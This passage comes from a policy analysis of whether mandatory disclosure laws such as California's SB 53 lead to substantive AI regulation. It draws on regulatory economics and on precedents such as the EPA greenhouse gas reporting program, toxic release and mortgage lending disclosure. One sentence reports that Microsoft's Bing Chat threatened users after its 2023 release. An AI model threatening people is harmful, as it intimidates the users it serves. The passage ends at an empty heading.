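Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, analyze the problem as a game between a regulator and the firms it wants to learn from. The regulator needs the firms because they know far more about their products, possible fixes and what a rule would cost. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was building a case for regulating tobacco, its laboratories tested cigarettes around the clock for signs of added nicotine and found nothing useful. The FDA learned much more from the industry's patent applications and former employees.

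Firms have a reason to withhold information from a regulator, because the more it learns about what they can do, the more easily it can design and justify stricter requirements later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The standard example is the Soviet factory manager who learned not to beat the production target because doing so raised the next year's target. Similarly, if an AI developer reports a cheap and effective safeguard, legislation the next year may require that safeguard and demand a better one.

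As a rough illustration, if a developer believes one candid report would raise the chance of a $100 million compliance cost by five percentage points, the report has an expected cost of $5 million. That is five times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation, and the Attorney General would have to discover an omission before seeking the penalty. The fine alone may therefore not be enough to make the developer report candidly, though it might still do so because it fears a whistleblower or a scandal, or because its managers think they should.

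Complete silence is rarer than selective disclosure, in which a company releases what suits it and leaves out the rest. Coglianese and colleagues mostly treat each firm as telling either everything or nothing, but they do describe one case of selective disclosure. Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex in the United States, where it reportedly caused about fifty more deaths before the company withdrew it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a milder example from AI. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem, but two years later it still hadn't published a report on how its technical and management choices had led to the threats.

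Without a legal duty to report, regulators hear mainly from firms with good news. A duty reduces this selective disclosure but doesn't eliminate it. Coglianese and colleagues note that regulators have to know what to ask for, and that they can easily spot a missing response but not an incomplete one. US law requires chemical companies to give the EPA their studies of toxic substances. When the EPA offered to waive penalties for past failures, companies handed over 11,000 previously undisclosed studies. Some said the old rules had been unclear, which may be true, but the agency had still been regulating without those studies.

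Companies can also avoid finding out about problems with their products. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against letting engineers describe possible design defects in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. A duty to disclose test results gives a developer a similar reason not to run a test that might go badly. Casper and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to assess risks as well as publish the assessments. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the developers choose the tests.

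In the worked example, these responses could easily wipe out the benefit of reporting. If companies would reveal 80% of high risks if nothing were at stake, but only 50% if they expected a strict rule to follow, that expectation would reduce the legislature's savings from the reports from 8 to zero.

### How regulators get firms to talk

Silence benefits an industry only if every firm stays silent. Coglianese and colleagues show this with an example of two firms. When both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If either one talks, the other does better by talking too. If a firm would get only 8 by talking while its rival stays silent, both can remain silent. But if one of them would get 11, perhaps because the resulting rule would hurt its rival more, it will talk whatever the other does.

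This happened with aerosol cans in the 1970s, when manufacturers were jointly resisting a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson Wax then announced that it would stop using them. Few of its products relied on CFCs, and it had developed a water-based alternative two decades earlier. The announcement showed the government that a ban was feasible, and it cost S.C. Johnson much less than it cost its competitors.

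An AI developer with unusually good security or testing could disagree with the rest of its industry in the same way. Lawmakers would learn from it that a practice is possible, but they should be more careful about concluding that the practice is necessary, since a developer that can meet a standard cheaply has an interest in seeing it imposed on others.

Regulators can also weaken the ratchet by making clear that a rule is coming with or without the industry's help. Firms then have a reason to share what they know, because the alternative is a clumsier rule. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in the use of CFCs and set up panels to work out how to achieve it. Companies that now had to find substitutes pooled their expertise on the panels, and the resulting substitutes eventually cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%. The substantive rule came first and produced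 much of the information that later made stricter rules possible, the reverse of SB 53's order.

Confidentiality may also help. Coglianese and colleagues argue that some secrecy can be worth the loss of public accountability, because a firm or employee that talks openly risks retaliation from the rest of the industry. That risk is a reason to exempt incident reports from public records requests, as SB 53 does, in addition to the security reasons the legislature gave. It is a stronger reason to protect voluntary tips than mandatory reports, since nobody can blame a company for filing what the law requires.

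### When silence is revealing

Under some conditions, lawmakers can learn from what a company leaves out. Suppose three developers have models with true risk scores of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and a legislature places heavier burdens on developers that appear riskier. If all three stay silent, the legislature assumes each has the average score, 5. The safest developer will then want to prove that its score is 2. Once it has, the average for the other two is 6.5, so the developer with a score of 5 will want to prove its score too. The legislature can conclude that the one still silent has a score of 8. Economists call this process unraveling.

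Unraveling works only if the legislature knows that each developer has a score to disclose. Otherwise, the riskiest developer can claim that it never ran the test. Outsiders must also be able to check the scores, or every developer will claim a 2. Publishing a score must do little harm to the developer, since a safe developer might otherwise stay silent to protect a trade secret. And each developer must benefit from its own good score. If the legislature plans a single rule for the whole industry, a safe developer may gain little by proving that it is safe, and developers again have an incentive to stay silent together.

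Some of SB 53's requirements meet these conditions better than others. A large developer must summarize the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, so if it describes its methods at length but is vague about the results, readers can reasonably suspect that the results were unflattering. A lack of incident reports is harder to interpret, because the developer may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

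The meaning of silence also depends on whether reporting is voluntary. If companies can choose to advertise good results, a missing result is bad news, but if they must report bad events, a missing report is good news only to the extent that they would have noticed and reported such an event. The worked example assumes that reports contain only alarms, so silence is always at least slightly reassuring. Lawmakers who treat a year without reports as proof of safety are assuming a high value of d, and they should be able to justify that assumption.

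### Too much information

A company can also hide a fact by surrounding it with thousands of others. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens in agency rulemaking, particularly at the EPA. By law an agency must consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, and almost nothing discourages them from submitting too much. Companies with large legal and technical staffs send letters, comments, data and petitions throughout the process. Public interest groups can't afford to keep up, so they drop out, and the agency hears mostly from the companies.

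Wagner calls the result information capture, meaning that a party gains control over a rule through the volume of information it supplies and the effort needed to process it. The party can wear others down without persuading them. Wagner stresses that this can happen without intent, because a company that thoroughly documents its position for a possible lawsuit has the same effect as one trying to overwhelm the agency.

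Her argument is about what companies submit while an agency is writing a rule, and it applies only partly to mandatory reports. A legislature doesn't have to consider every page it receives. SB 53 covers few companies and requires only a short statement about each incident. Flooding is a greater danger with frameworks and transparency reports, which have no length limit and may require specialist knowledge to understand. The danger would grow if New York's new office based a regulation on years of such documents.

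In the worked example, overload has the same effect as concealment. If companies disclose 80% of high risks but the staff who read the reports recognize only 60% of those disclosed, the effective detection rate is 0.48. That is below the threshold of 0.53, so the reports are worth nothing.

Demanding more detail to counter selective disclosure makes overload worse. Standard formats would help with both problems, because a blank field is easy to spot and two companies' answers to the same question are easy to compare. Wagner's proposals include making participants filter their submissions and appointing advocates for groups that can't afford to take part. Paying independent experts to read and criticize AI disclosures would be a similar measure.

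### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

AI policy researchers disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should have before they act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics, argues that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies. The 2025 California Report, which Bommasani helped lead, puts more weight on producing the evidence. Because existing evidence is so limited, it recommends laws that generate more by requiring disclosure and protecting outside researchers who test models. It also says that evidence should include simulations, adversarial tests and lessons from other industries, so lawmakers don't have to wait for people to get hurt.

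Casper and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to the 2024 essay. They agree that evidence is indispensable but think the existing evidence is biased toward inaction. Companies choose what to reveal. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure and often get industry funding. A good record can also mislead when the danger is new. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

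Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three quotations urging caution and ask readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation. The similarity shows that the argument is easy to abuse, but it doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong. A better test of good faith is whether people who call for more evidence also support laws that would produce it. Casper and colleagues criticize the 2024 essay for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to for-profit companies. A later version of the essay includes a general note about unlisted affiliations.

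Despite the sharp tone, the two sides agree on what to do first. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they work. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their fifteen proposals include risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and the California Report also favors all three in some form. Both sides could support most of SB 53, although Casper and colleagues would add independent risk assessments and have developers register their models with the government.

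The remaining disagreement is about what lawmakers should do if the evidence stays weak. In the worked example, the strict rule is better whenever the chance of high risk is above one in six. A legislature that required proof that high risk was more likely than not would choose the light rule at a 30% chance and accept an expected cost of 30 instead of 14. Reports would help that legislature a great deal, but they would have to reveal more than 53% of high risks for it to do as well as one that had acted on the odds. This supports Casper and colleagues' warning about high evidentiary standards, at least when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of the rule. If the strict rule did as much damage as the harm it prevented, a more-likely-than-not standard would be right.

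A high standard does give officials a stronger incentive to do research, Stephenson observes, because they must prove their case before acting. But this works only if they want to act and can find the proof. AI companies hold much of that proof, and those that oppose a rule benefit when officials fail to find it.

The two sides could narrow the dispute by agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger which rule, as governments sometimes do in fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on how to respond if it does. An advance agreement would also stop either side from changing its standard of proof after seeing the reports. The drawback is again the ratchet effect, because companies would know from a published trigger exactly which finding to avoid.

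### A step toward rules or a substitute for them

Industry lawyers sometimes worry that disclosure is a slippery slope toward regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if substantive rules do follow, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. The second point is convincing, but the first assumes too much, because a disclosure law can lead to further rules even if nobody learns anything from the disclosures.

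A disclosure law may make later rules more likely by changing who has a stake in the issue. The law gives some officials the job of thinking about AI risk every year, and they may come to want more authority. Journalists and advocacy groups get a regular occasion to raise the subject. Companies that already follow good practices may start to favor making them compulsory. When the FDA was preparing rules for dietary supplements, larger manufacturers shared information with it partly because they hoped the rules would hold irresponsible competitors to the same standard. Once companies have hired compliance staff and written safety frameworks, a rule that builds on them also costs less than it would have at the start.

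The opposite argument is that disclosure reduces the pressure for stronger regulation. Legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with AI. Opponents of the next bill can say that the state should wait for the results of the last one, and repeat this the following year. An industry that expects some kind of law may support disclosure for this reason, much as the cigarette companies lobbied for a one-line warning. Stephenson treats the general question as open. In discussing climate policy, he says the EPA could not know in advance whether small steps by an agency would prompt or inhibit broader legislation.

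If good reports show that a risk is low, lawmakers should lose interest in regulating it. It is worrying if pressure for rules fades because the disclosure law has passed, before anyone has read a report. Researchers should be able to tell these cases apart by checking whether opponents of a later bill cite what the disclosures contain or only the existence of the law.

It is harder to tell whether disclosure caused the rules that follow it. A legislature that passes a disclosure law is usually already worried about the subject and might have regulated it anyway. An accident or an election in the meantime could also explain the new rule. Counting the disclosure laws that were followed by substantive rules therefore tends to exaggerate how often disclosure helped produce them. Counting the disclosure laws that no substantive rules followed is also misleading, because some legislatures choose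 disclosure when they lack the votes for anything else.

A legislature can reduce the risk of substitution by setting a date in the original law for deciding on substantive rules, which SB 53 does not do. With such a date, opponents would have to argue about the evidence, though they could still claim it was too weak.

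## The EPA greenhouse gas reporting program as a precedent

In December 2007, in the appropriations act for fiscal 2008, Congress told the EPA to require companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions "in all sectors of the economy of the United States". Congress did not say what the EPA should do with the reports, and it set no date for deciding on substantive rules.

The resulting Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected data since 2010, so it offers a much longer test of requiring disclosure first and regulating later than any AI statute can. The EPA has used the data in several later rules. But the agency has never used most of the data to set an emissions limit, and it now cites that as a reason to end most of the program.

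### How the program works

According to *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), EPA's proposal to end most of the program, Congress wanted data from fuel suppliers as well as from the factories and power plants that burn the fuel. A second spending act required EPA to publish a final rule by June 26, 2009, but the agency did not publish one until October 30.

The most obvious use for the data was a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited national emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed such a bill in June 2009, but the Senate gave up on its version in 2010. Companies filed their first reports, which covered 2010 emissions, in 2011, too late to inform either bill.

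A facility generally has to report if it emits at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, roughly as much as 5,000 cars. Carbon dioxide equivalent measures gases by how much they warm the planet. The EPA counts a ton of methane as 28 tons of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over a century. The agency chose the threshold to cover most emissions without including many small sources. About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites now report, in 47 categories such as cement plants and landfills. The 2009 rule also covered livestock manure, but Congress has barred the EPA from spending money on that part, so the agency has never collected that data.

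Most facilities calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. Under the simplest method, a factory that burns 500 million cubic feet of natural gas in a year multiplies that volume by a standard energy content (0.001026 million British thermal units per cubic foot) and then by a standard emission factor (53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units). The result is about 27,200 metric tons, so the factory has to report. Other methods require a facility to test the energy or carbon content of its fuel, and some large units must monitor their smokestacks continuously.

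In 2009 the EPA considered making companies hire outside verifiers but decided to check the reports itself. A company official certifies each report, software flags missing or implausible entries, and EPA staff follow up with the company. These checks can catch a misplaced decimal point but not an error in the formula that the EPA told the company to use.

### Which rules used the data

The EPA says the program's data helped inform three sets of emission standards, those for oil and gas sites and for landfills in 2016 and those for power plants in 2024. The agency wants to end the program, so it has reason to play down the data's usefulness, which makes its admission about the three rules fairly credible.

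The landfill standards are the clearest of the three. Rotting waste gives off methane mixed with small amounts of other organic compounds. Under rules from 1996, large landfills had to collect their gas once they emitted 50 metric tons of those other compounds a year. In 2014 the EPA proposed lowering this threshold to 40 tons for new landfills. It then updated its model of the country's landfills with data that operators of more than 1,000 sites had filed under the reporting program, such as when a landfill opened and how much waste it held. In 2015 it proposed a threshold of 34 tons, and in 2016 it adopted that figure for new and existing landfills.

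The timing suggests that the data helped change the number, but it is hard to say how much of the six-ton difference came from it, because the EPA also revised its methods between the two proposals and the Obama administration had made methane a priority. The program doesn't collect data on emissions of the compounds in the trigger, so the agency estimated them from physical facts about each site, which operators knew well and had little reason to distort.

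The 2016 methane standards for new oil and gas sites are a weaker case, because the EPA had no mandated data on two parts of the industry when it wrote them. The standards required companies to capture gas when they finish a fractured oil well, and to look for leaks at well sites and compressor stations. But the reporting program didn't cover fractured oil well completions, or the stations that gather gas from many wells, until the EPA extended it in October 2015. The first reports on them were due in 2017, after the standards were final.

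In 2016, the EPA sharply raised its national estimate of methane emissions from oil and gas production, partly because company reports had given it better counts of the equipment at well sites. The higher estimate made the standards easier to justify, though it is hard to identify a requirement that would have been different without it.

The standards also led to better information, as the Montreal Protocol did. In November 2016 the EPA added monitoring methods to the oil and gas reports to match the new standards, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*.

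That same month the EPA began work on standards for existing oil and gas sites. It sent companies a separate demand for details about their equipment and emission controls, evidently because it didn't think five years of reports were enough. The next administration withdrew the demand in March 2017.

By March 2024, when the EPA issued new methane standards for new and existing sites, oil and gas companies had been reporting their emissions for more than a decade. The agency used their data in some of its background estimates, but the Super Emitter Program, one of the most distinctive parts of the rule, drew much more on outside research. The program allows certified third parties to report leaks of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour, which the operator must then investigate. Researchers using aircraft and satellites had shown how much these leaks matter, which company reports could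 hardly have done because they mostly left such leaks out.

### Dividing up the refrigerant market

The data made the most difference in a rule about hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that are also powerful greenhouse gases. In December 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut in their production and consumption by 2036. The law based the baseline for that cut mainly on the average for 2011 to 2013, and companies had already reported their production and imports for those years to the EPA. In 2021 the agency also used their reports to divide up the first allowances, giving each company a share based on its three highest years between 2011 and 2019.

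The figures companies had filed years earlier, for another purpose, were easier to trust than old records the EPA could have requested in 2021. By then, every company would have known that a higher figure meant a larger and more valuable allowance. The main gap in the earlier figures was that some importers had been too small to report, so the EPA had to look for them separately.

Congress was largely following an international agreement from 2016 when it passed this law, and many manufacturers supported the phase-down. The reporting program contributed little to the decision to regulate, but it helped the EPA write a workable rule.

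The four tests of use give quite different results for these rules:

| Rule | Did the data exist in time? | Did the EPA cite them? | Did they change the content? | Could other sources have replaced them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landfills, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Probably, through the lower trigger | Yes, with a one-time survey |
| Oil and gas methane, 2016 | Only in part | Yes | No clear sign of it | Mostly |
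| Oil and gas methane, 2024 | Yes, but under the older methods | Yes | Little, at least on large leaks | Yes, and outside studies were better on large leaks |
| HFC allowances, 2021 | Yes, with gaps | Yes | Yes, they determined companies' shares | Not reliably |

The oil and gas standards also changed with each administration, despite good data. In August 2020 the first Trump administration weakened the 2016 standards, and Congress later reversed that decision, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Rollback of Methane Regulations Tests Corporate Commitments*. The Biden administration issued stricter standards in 2024. In October 2026 the EPA proposed loosening those, partly by abolishing the Super Emitter Program and by letting oil wells burn off unwanted gas that the 2024 rule would have required them to send to a pipeline (EPA, 2026). Companies kept filing reports throughout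 these years, but who held office explains the changes much better than anything in the reports.

The power plant standards didn't last either. The EPA (2026) repealed most of them in September 2026 and proposed to rescind every remaining greenhouse gas standard for the sector.

### Why reported numbers can mislead

Standard factors work well for carbon dioxide from fuel, because nearly all the carbon in the fuel ends up in the air. They work much less well for methane leaks, which depend on whether equipment is broken.

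Many well sites have controllers that use gas pressure to open and close valves, releasing a little gas each time. For years, companies estimated emissions from one common type by multiplying the number of devices by 13.5 cubic feet of gas an hour. A company with 1,000 of them running all year would report about 118 million cubic feet even if half of them were stuck open, and repairing them would not change the figure. A rule-maker could use the figure to work out how many controllers the company had, but not how much gas they released.

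An average is also easy to get wrong when a few sites produce most of the emissions. In a hypothetical industry of 100 sites, 95 leak 1 ton a year and the other five leak 100 tons each, for a total of 595 tons. If researchers measure ten sites at random to work out an emission factor, there is a 58% chance that they miss all five of the largest emitters. They would then set the factor at 1 ton per site, and the industry would report 100 tons.

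In this example, the reports would mislead the rule-maker about the remedy as well as the total. Finding and fixing the five bad sites would remove 84% of the leakage, but if every site seems to leak the same amount, the natural rule is to require slightly better equipment everywhere. Collecting more reports based on the same factor would only make that rule look better supported.

In *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (2018), Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the industry emitted 13 million metric tons of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the EPA's inventory showed. They combined ground measurements from several hundred sites and checked the results against aircraft measurements over regions that produced about 30% of the country's gas. They thought the most likely reason for the gap was that the inventory's methods missed emissions from equipment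 that wasn't working normally.

The inventory they used for comparison is separate from the reporting program. It is the EPA's yearly estimate of all US emissions, including those from sites too small to report. The EPA prepares it partly from the program's data, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Why the Oil Industry Needs the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* explains, but also from other studies and statistics. So the 60% figure doesn't measure how much companies underreported. The gap between measured emissions and the companies' own reports would probably be larger, but part of it would come from small sites that don't have to report, and much of the rest from companies correctly following a poor method.

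Later measurements suggest a larger gap. A Stanford-led study in 2024 estimated that oil and gas facilities emit on average three times as much methane as the EPA's figures imply, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtained EPA records on the program. In both studies, researchers could fly over a gas field and measure what was in the air, so they didn't depend on companies to admit anything.

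### Congress asks for better data

In 2022 Congress created a charge on methane that large oil and gas facilities emitted above set limits. It was to start at $900 a ton for 2024 and rise to $1,500 a ton for 2026. The charge depended on what companies reported, so an inaccurate emission factor could make a careful company pay too much or a careless one pay too little. Congress therefore told the EPA to revise oil and gas reporting so that it relied on "empirical data" and reflected total methane emissions.

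The EPA's May 2024 revision required companies to start counting large one-off leaks and to use new methods for equipment such as valve controllers. It also let them substitute measurements for standard factors in many cases. But a company that can choose may measure only where it expects a result below the factor, which would make the total less accurate even though more of it came from measurement.

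Forecasts by people advising the industry show that companies expected their reported methane emissions to rise, making the old reports look low. The National Security Archive quotes an energy analyst who warned a private trade meeting in 2023 of a "major PR headache". In 2025 a consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane could increase by four to ten times, while another later put the general increase at about 16%.

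The new methods took effect on January 1, 2025, after the EPA had finished the 2024 methane standards. In March 2025 Congress cancelled the EPA's rule for collecting the methane charge, and in July it postponed the charge until 2034. The better data therefore lost their most immediate use before companies had filed the first full set.

### The proposal to end the program

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories. Most oil and gas companies would also stop reporting, but they would resume with their emissions for 2034, when the charge is due to return. Local gas distribution companies, which don't have to pay the charge, would stop permanently.

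The EPA's case for ending the program is partly legal. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets the agency demand information for purposes such as writing standards, finding violations and carrying out the act. In 2009 the EPA thought this was enough to support the whole program, but it now argues that continuous reporting needs a closer connection to a specific purpose in the act. Jenks and Dewey (2025), in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, call this an aggressive argument that would limit the agency's power to collect such data if the courts accepted it. A later administration could then find it hard to restart the program without help from Congress.

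The EPA also argues that, even if it has the power to collect the data, they are no longer necessary. It has not used most of them for other parts of the Clean Air Act and has no plans to write standards for most of the industries concerned. In a press release, the EPA (2025) called the program "not directly related to a potential regulation". This is true largely because the agency has decided not to regulate, and the next administration might want to reconsider that decision.

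The agency's stronger argument is that it could send companies a targeted request whenever it needed information. Such a request can be tailored to what the agency needs to know, and the EPA used one in 2016. But an incoming administration cancelled that request within months. Companies answering a targeted request also know what rule is coming, which gives them a reason to slant their answers. And a request sent in 2030 would be a poor way to learn what a factory emitted in 2026.

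The EPA considered making the program voluntary but rejected the idea, partly because it might receive "incomplete or piecemeal reports" that it could not easily verify. This is useful evidence of what a mandate adds because it comes from an agency that was trying to end the mandate.

The EPA estimates that the program costs companies $303 million a year. Oil and gas companies account for $256 million of that, or very roughly $110,000 per facility. All the other categories together cost about $47 million, or around $8,000 per reporter. Reporting in these cheaper categories would end permanently, while most oil and gas reporting would resume in 2034. Only the oil and gas data was protected by a use that Congress had written into the Clean Air Act.

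Many reporting companies asked the EPA to keep the program. ExxonMobil, Shell, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce all did, according to the National Security Archive. They use the data to show investors their progress and to support claims for tax credits, such as the one for storing carbon dioxide underground. Several of the same groups also pressed the EPA to loosen the new methane methods. These two requests are consistent if the groups value an official record that makes them look good. The oil company Continental Resources wanted to abolish the program, and the Ohio Oil and Gas Association wanted to make it voluntary.

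Environmental groups objected for different reasons. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) argued that suspending methane reporting goes against Congress's instructions and would hurt the credibility of US companies' emissions claims abroad. State governments could also lose a source of data. The EPA acknowledges that several states use the data and methods for their own inventories, but it says they can collect the information under their own laws.

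The program was still legally in force in early December 2026, though barely working. In February the EPA moved the deadline for reports on 2025 from March 31 to October 30 and left the rest of its proposal for later, according to the agency's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The EPA expected to finish the repeal by the new deadline, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026), but there was no sign that it had. On December 8 Targeted News Service carried a letter from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense opposing an extension of the deadline for 2025, which suggests that the EPA was moving it again. The 2025 reports would be the first full ones under the methods that Congress asked for in 2022.

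### How AI disclosures compare

SB 53 and the EPA's program both put disclosure first, but the EPA had several advantages that California lacks.

The EPA program measures emissions in a common unit. A ton of methane does the same damage whichever company emits it, so the EPA can add a gas field's emissions to a landfill's or compare two refineries. AI developers have no agreed unit of catastrophic risk. Training compute is easy to compare, but it measures what went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Under SB 53, each large developer also chooses its own danger thresholds, so two companies could both report that a model was below the threshold but be referring to different levels of danger.

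The landfill rule suggests a partial way around this, because the EPA made good use of facts about each site that could be reported without a theory of harm. Comparable facts for AI might be how many days outside testers had with a model, or how many employees could copy its weights. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose either, but a legislature could add both requirements without first agreeing on how to measure risk.

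The EPA also receives reports from thousands of facilities. With about 2,300 in oil and gas alone, it can see what is normal and which sites stand out. There are too few AI developers for such comparisons, but officials could read every AI report in full, and a committee could write to each company with a question. The EPA's argument for targeted requests is therefore stronger for AI than for emissions. Regular reporting would still be better for building a history, as the HFC case shows, especially if companies file before they know how a later law will use their answers.

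Outsiders can also check emissions data more easily than AI disclosures. The EPA publishes figures for named facilities, and researchers can measure methane from the air without the owner's permission. They have no comparable way to observe a model that a company uses only internally. If AI developers' standard methods missed the worst cases, as the methane factors did, it could take much longer for anyone to notice.

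The EPA also had legal authority of a kind that no California agency has over frontier models. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the EPA could turn its data into emission standards without a new law. Yet it set standards for only a few of the reporting industries, so authority doesn't ensure that anyone will use the data. A new reading of the statute can also narrow that authority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*, the EPA reinterpreted the act in February 2026 and rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards based on it. The California Legislature, by contrast, doesn't have to fit its rules into a decades-old statute.

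The EPA could also work slowly because most landfills changed little in the roughly five years between the first emissions reports and the landfill standards that used them. At that pace, the first rule to draw on SB 53's reports would arrive in 2031, and those reports would cover models that developers had probably replaced long before.

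## Other disclosure laws and the rules that followed them

Congress and New York City have also required disclosure in other fields. Four of the five laws below preceded substantive rules in the same field. One of those rules, on pay for Uber and Lyft drivers, used a reported figure directly in its formula. The fifth law, on minerals from war zones, has produced company reports since 2014 but no federal limit on what companies may buy.

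### Toxic releases and the Clean Air Act

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires US manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they release. The EPA publishes the reports, plant by plant, as the Toxics Release Inventory.

In April 1989, the EPA announced that companies had put 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987, the first year the reports covered (EPA 1989). The agency had been able to regulate hazardous air pollutants since 1970 but had regulated only seven. President George H. W. Bush proposed a stronger law in mid-1989 and signed it in November 1990. The law, the Clean Air Act Amendments, listed 189 pollutants and required the EPA to set standards for large sources based on what the cleanest plants already achieved.

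Officials used the inventory to argue for the law. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites the 2.7 billion pounds as proof that the problem was widespread. EPA Administrator William Reilly urged Congress to act when he presented the next year's figures. He also said the agency had used the data to negotiate 80% cuts in toxic air emissions at the 40 worst plants, according to EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available*.

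It is much harder to find an effect on what the law required. A national total can show that a problem is large, but not which standard would fix it. Congress based the new standards on technology mainly because the old approach, which made the EPA find a safe level for each pollutant, had led to years of delay. The inventory may have influenced one provision, under which a plant that cut its emissions by 90% early could get six extra years to meet the new standard. The plant generally had to measure the cut from 1987 or later. The inventory also starts in 1987, though that could be a coincidence.

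The figures made it easy to rank plants by the weight of their releases, but not by how dangerous those releases were. This weakness matters for any law that relies on counts. In 1989, the EPA reported 9.7 billion pounds of releases into streams and other bodies of water, more than three times the air total. Most of that was sodium sulfate, a low-toxicity salt that the EPA removed from the list that year.

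### Mortgage lending

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 was a response to redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighborhoods, often Black ones. Lenders in metropolitan areas had to publish the number and value of the home loans they made in each census tract. They didn't have to report rejected applications, so a bank that made few loans in a neighborhood could say that few people there had applied.

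Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977, soon after lenders published their first figures. The act required lenders to meet the credit needs of their communities and made their record a factor in merger approvals, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination*. Senator William Proxmire sponsored both this act and the earlier disclosure law, so the data may have contributed little to the act's passage.

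The gap in the reports lasted until 1989. That year the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used the Freedom of Information Act to get loan approval rates from the regulator of savings and loans, a type of mortgage lender. These lenders had turned down Black applicants twice as often as white ones. Multinational Monitor (1992) credits the newspaper's story with helping to pass amendments that made lenders report the outcome of each application and the applicant's race, sex and income. SB 53's public records exemption would stop a journalist from getting incident reports through a similar records request.

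The new reports confirmed the disparity across the country, but lenders replied that factors other than race explained it. Nobody could check this claim because the data collected under the act didn't include applicants' credit histories or debts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked local lenders for the missing information and used it in a 1992 study to test their explanation (Boston Fed, 2020). In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues found that the lenders were partly right. Minority applicants did have more debt and weaker credit histories on average, and accounting for such differences reduced the ratio of minority to white denial rates from 2.7 to about 1.6. The mandated data had exaggerated how much of the gap race alone could explain, but they had also given the researchers a reason to investigate.

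Federal agencies then became more active. In 1992 the Justice Department settled a landmark discrimination case against Decatur Federal, a lender in the Atlanta area. In 1994 the agencies said that statistical analysis of loan files could prove discrimination if it controlled for legitimate explanations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, published a critique that called interpreting such statistics partly an art and used the Boston study as an example. Other critics found errors in the study's data, but most reanalyses still found a racial gap.

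Most of this was enforcement of laws from 1968 and 1974 that already banned discrimination. The clearest effect on a rule came in 1995, when regulators rewrote the standards for judging banks under the Community Reinvestment Act. Examiners, who had concentrated on procedures and paperwork, now used the mortgage reports to look mainly at the loans a bank had made. The change came 20 years after the original disclosure law and about five years after lenders began to report individual applications.

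### Energy use in New York buildings

In 2009 New York City passed Local Law 84, which required owners of buildings larger than 50,000 square feet to report their energy and water use every year. Owners file through Portfolio Manager, free software from the EPA, and the city publishes the results for each building. The city later extended the requirement to buildings larger than 25,000 square feet.

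Local Law 97, passed in 2019, caps greenhouse gas emissions from most buildings of that size. The caps took effect in 2024 and tighten in 2030. The first cap for offices is 8.46 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per square foot, so an office building of 100,000 square feet may emit up to 846 metric tons a year. If it emits 1,000 tons, its owner can be fined up to $268 for each of the 154 excess tons, or up to $41,272 in total.

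With nearly a decade of reports, the city could estimate how many buildings would exceed a given cap. Estimates at the time suggested that about a fifth would exceed the first limits and about three quarters would exceed the 2030 limits unless they improved. The City Council could have demanded a 40% cut in emissions without building-level data, but it would have had little idea which owners would have to pay for it.

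The reports also influenced the categories in the rule. The 2019 law used broad groups from the building code, which put very different businesses under the same cap. In 2022 the Department of Buildings adopted separate limits for about 60 property types, which it took from the software owners had been using to file their reports.

The city had already committed to large emission cuts, so the data probably had little influence on its decision to regulate, but they did help set the numbers in the regulation.

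### How trip records became a pay formula

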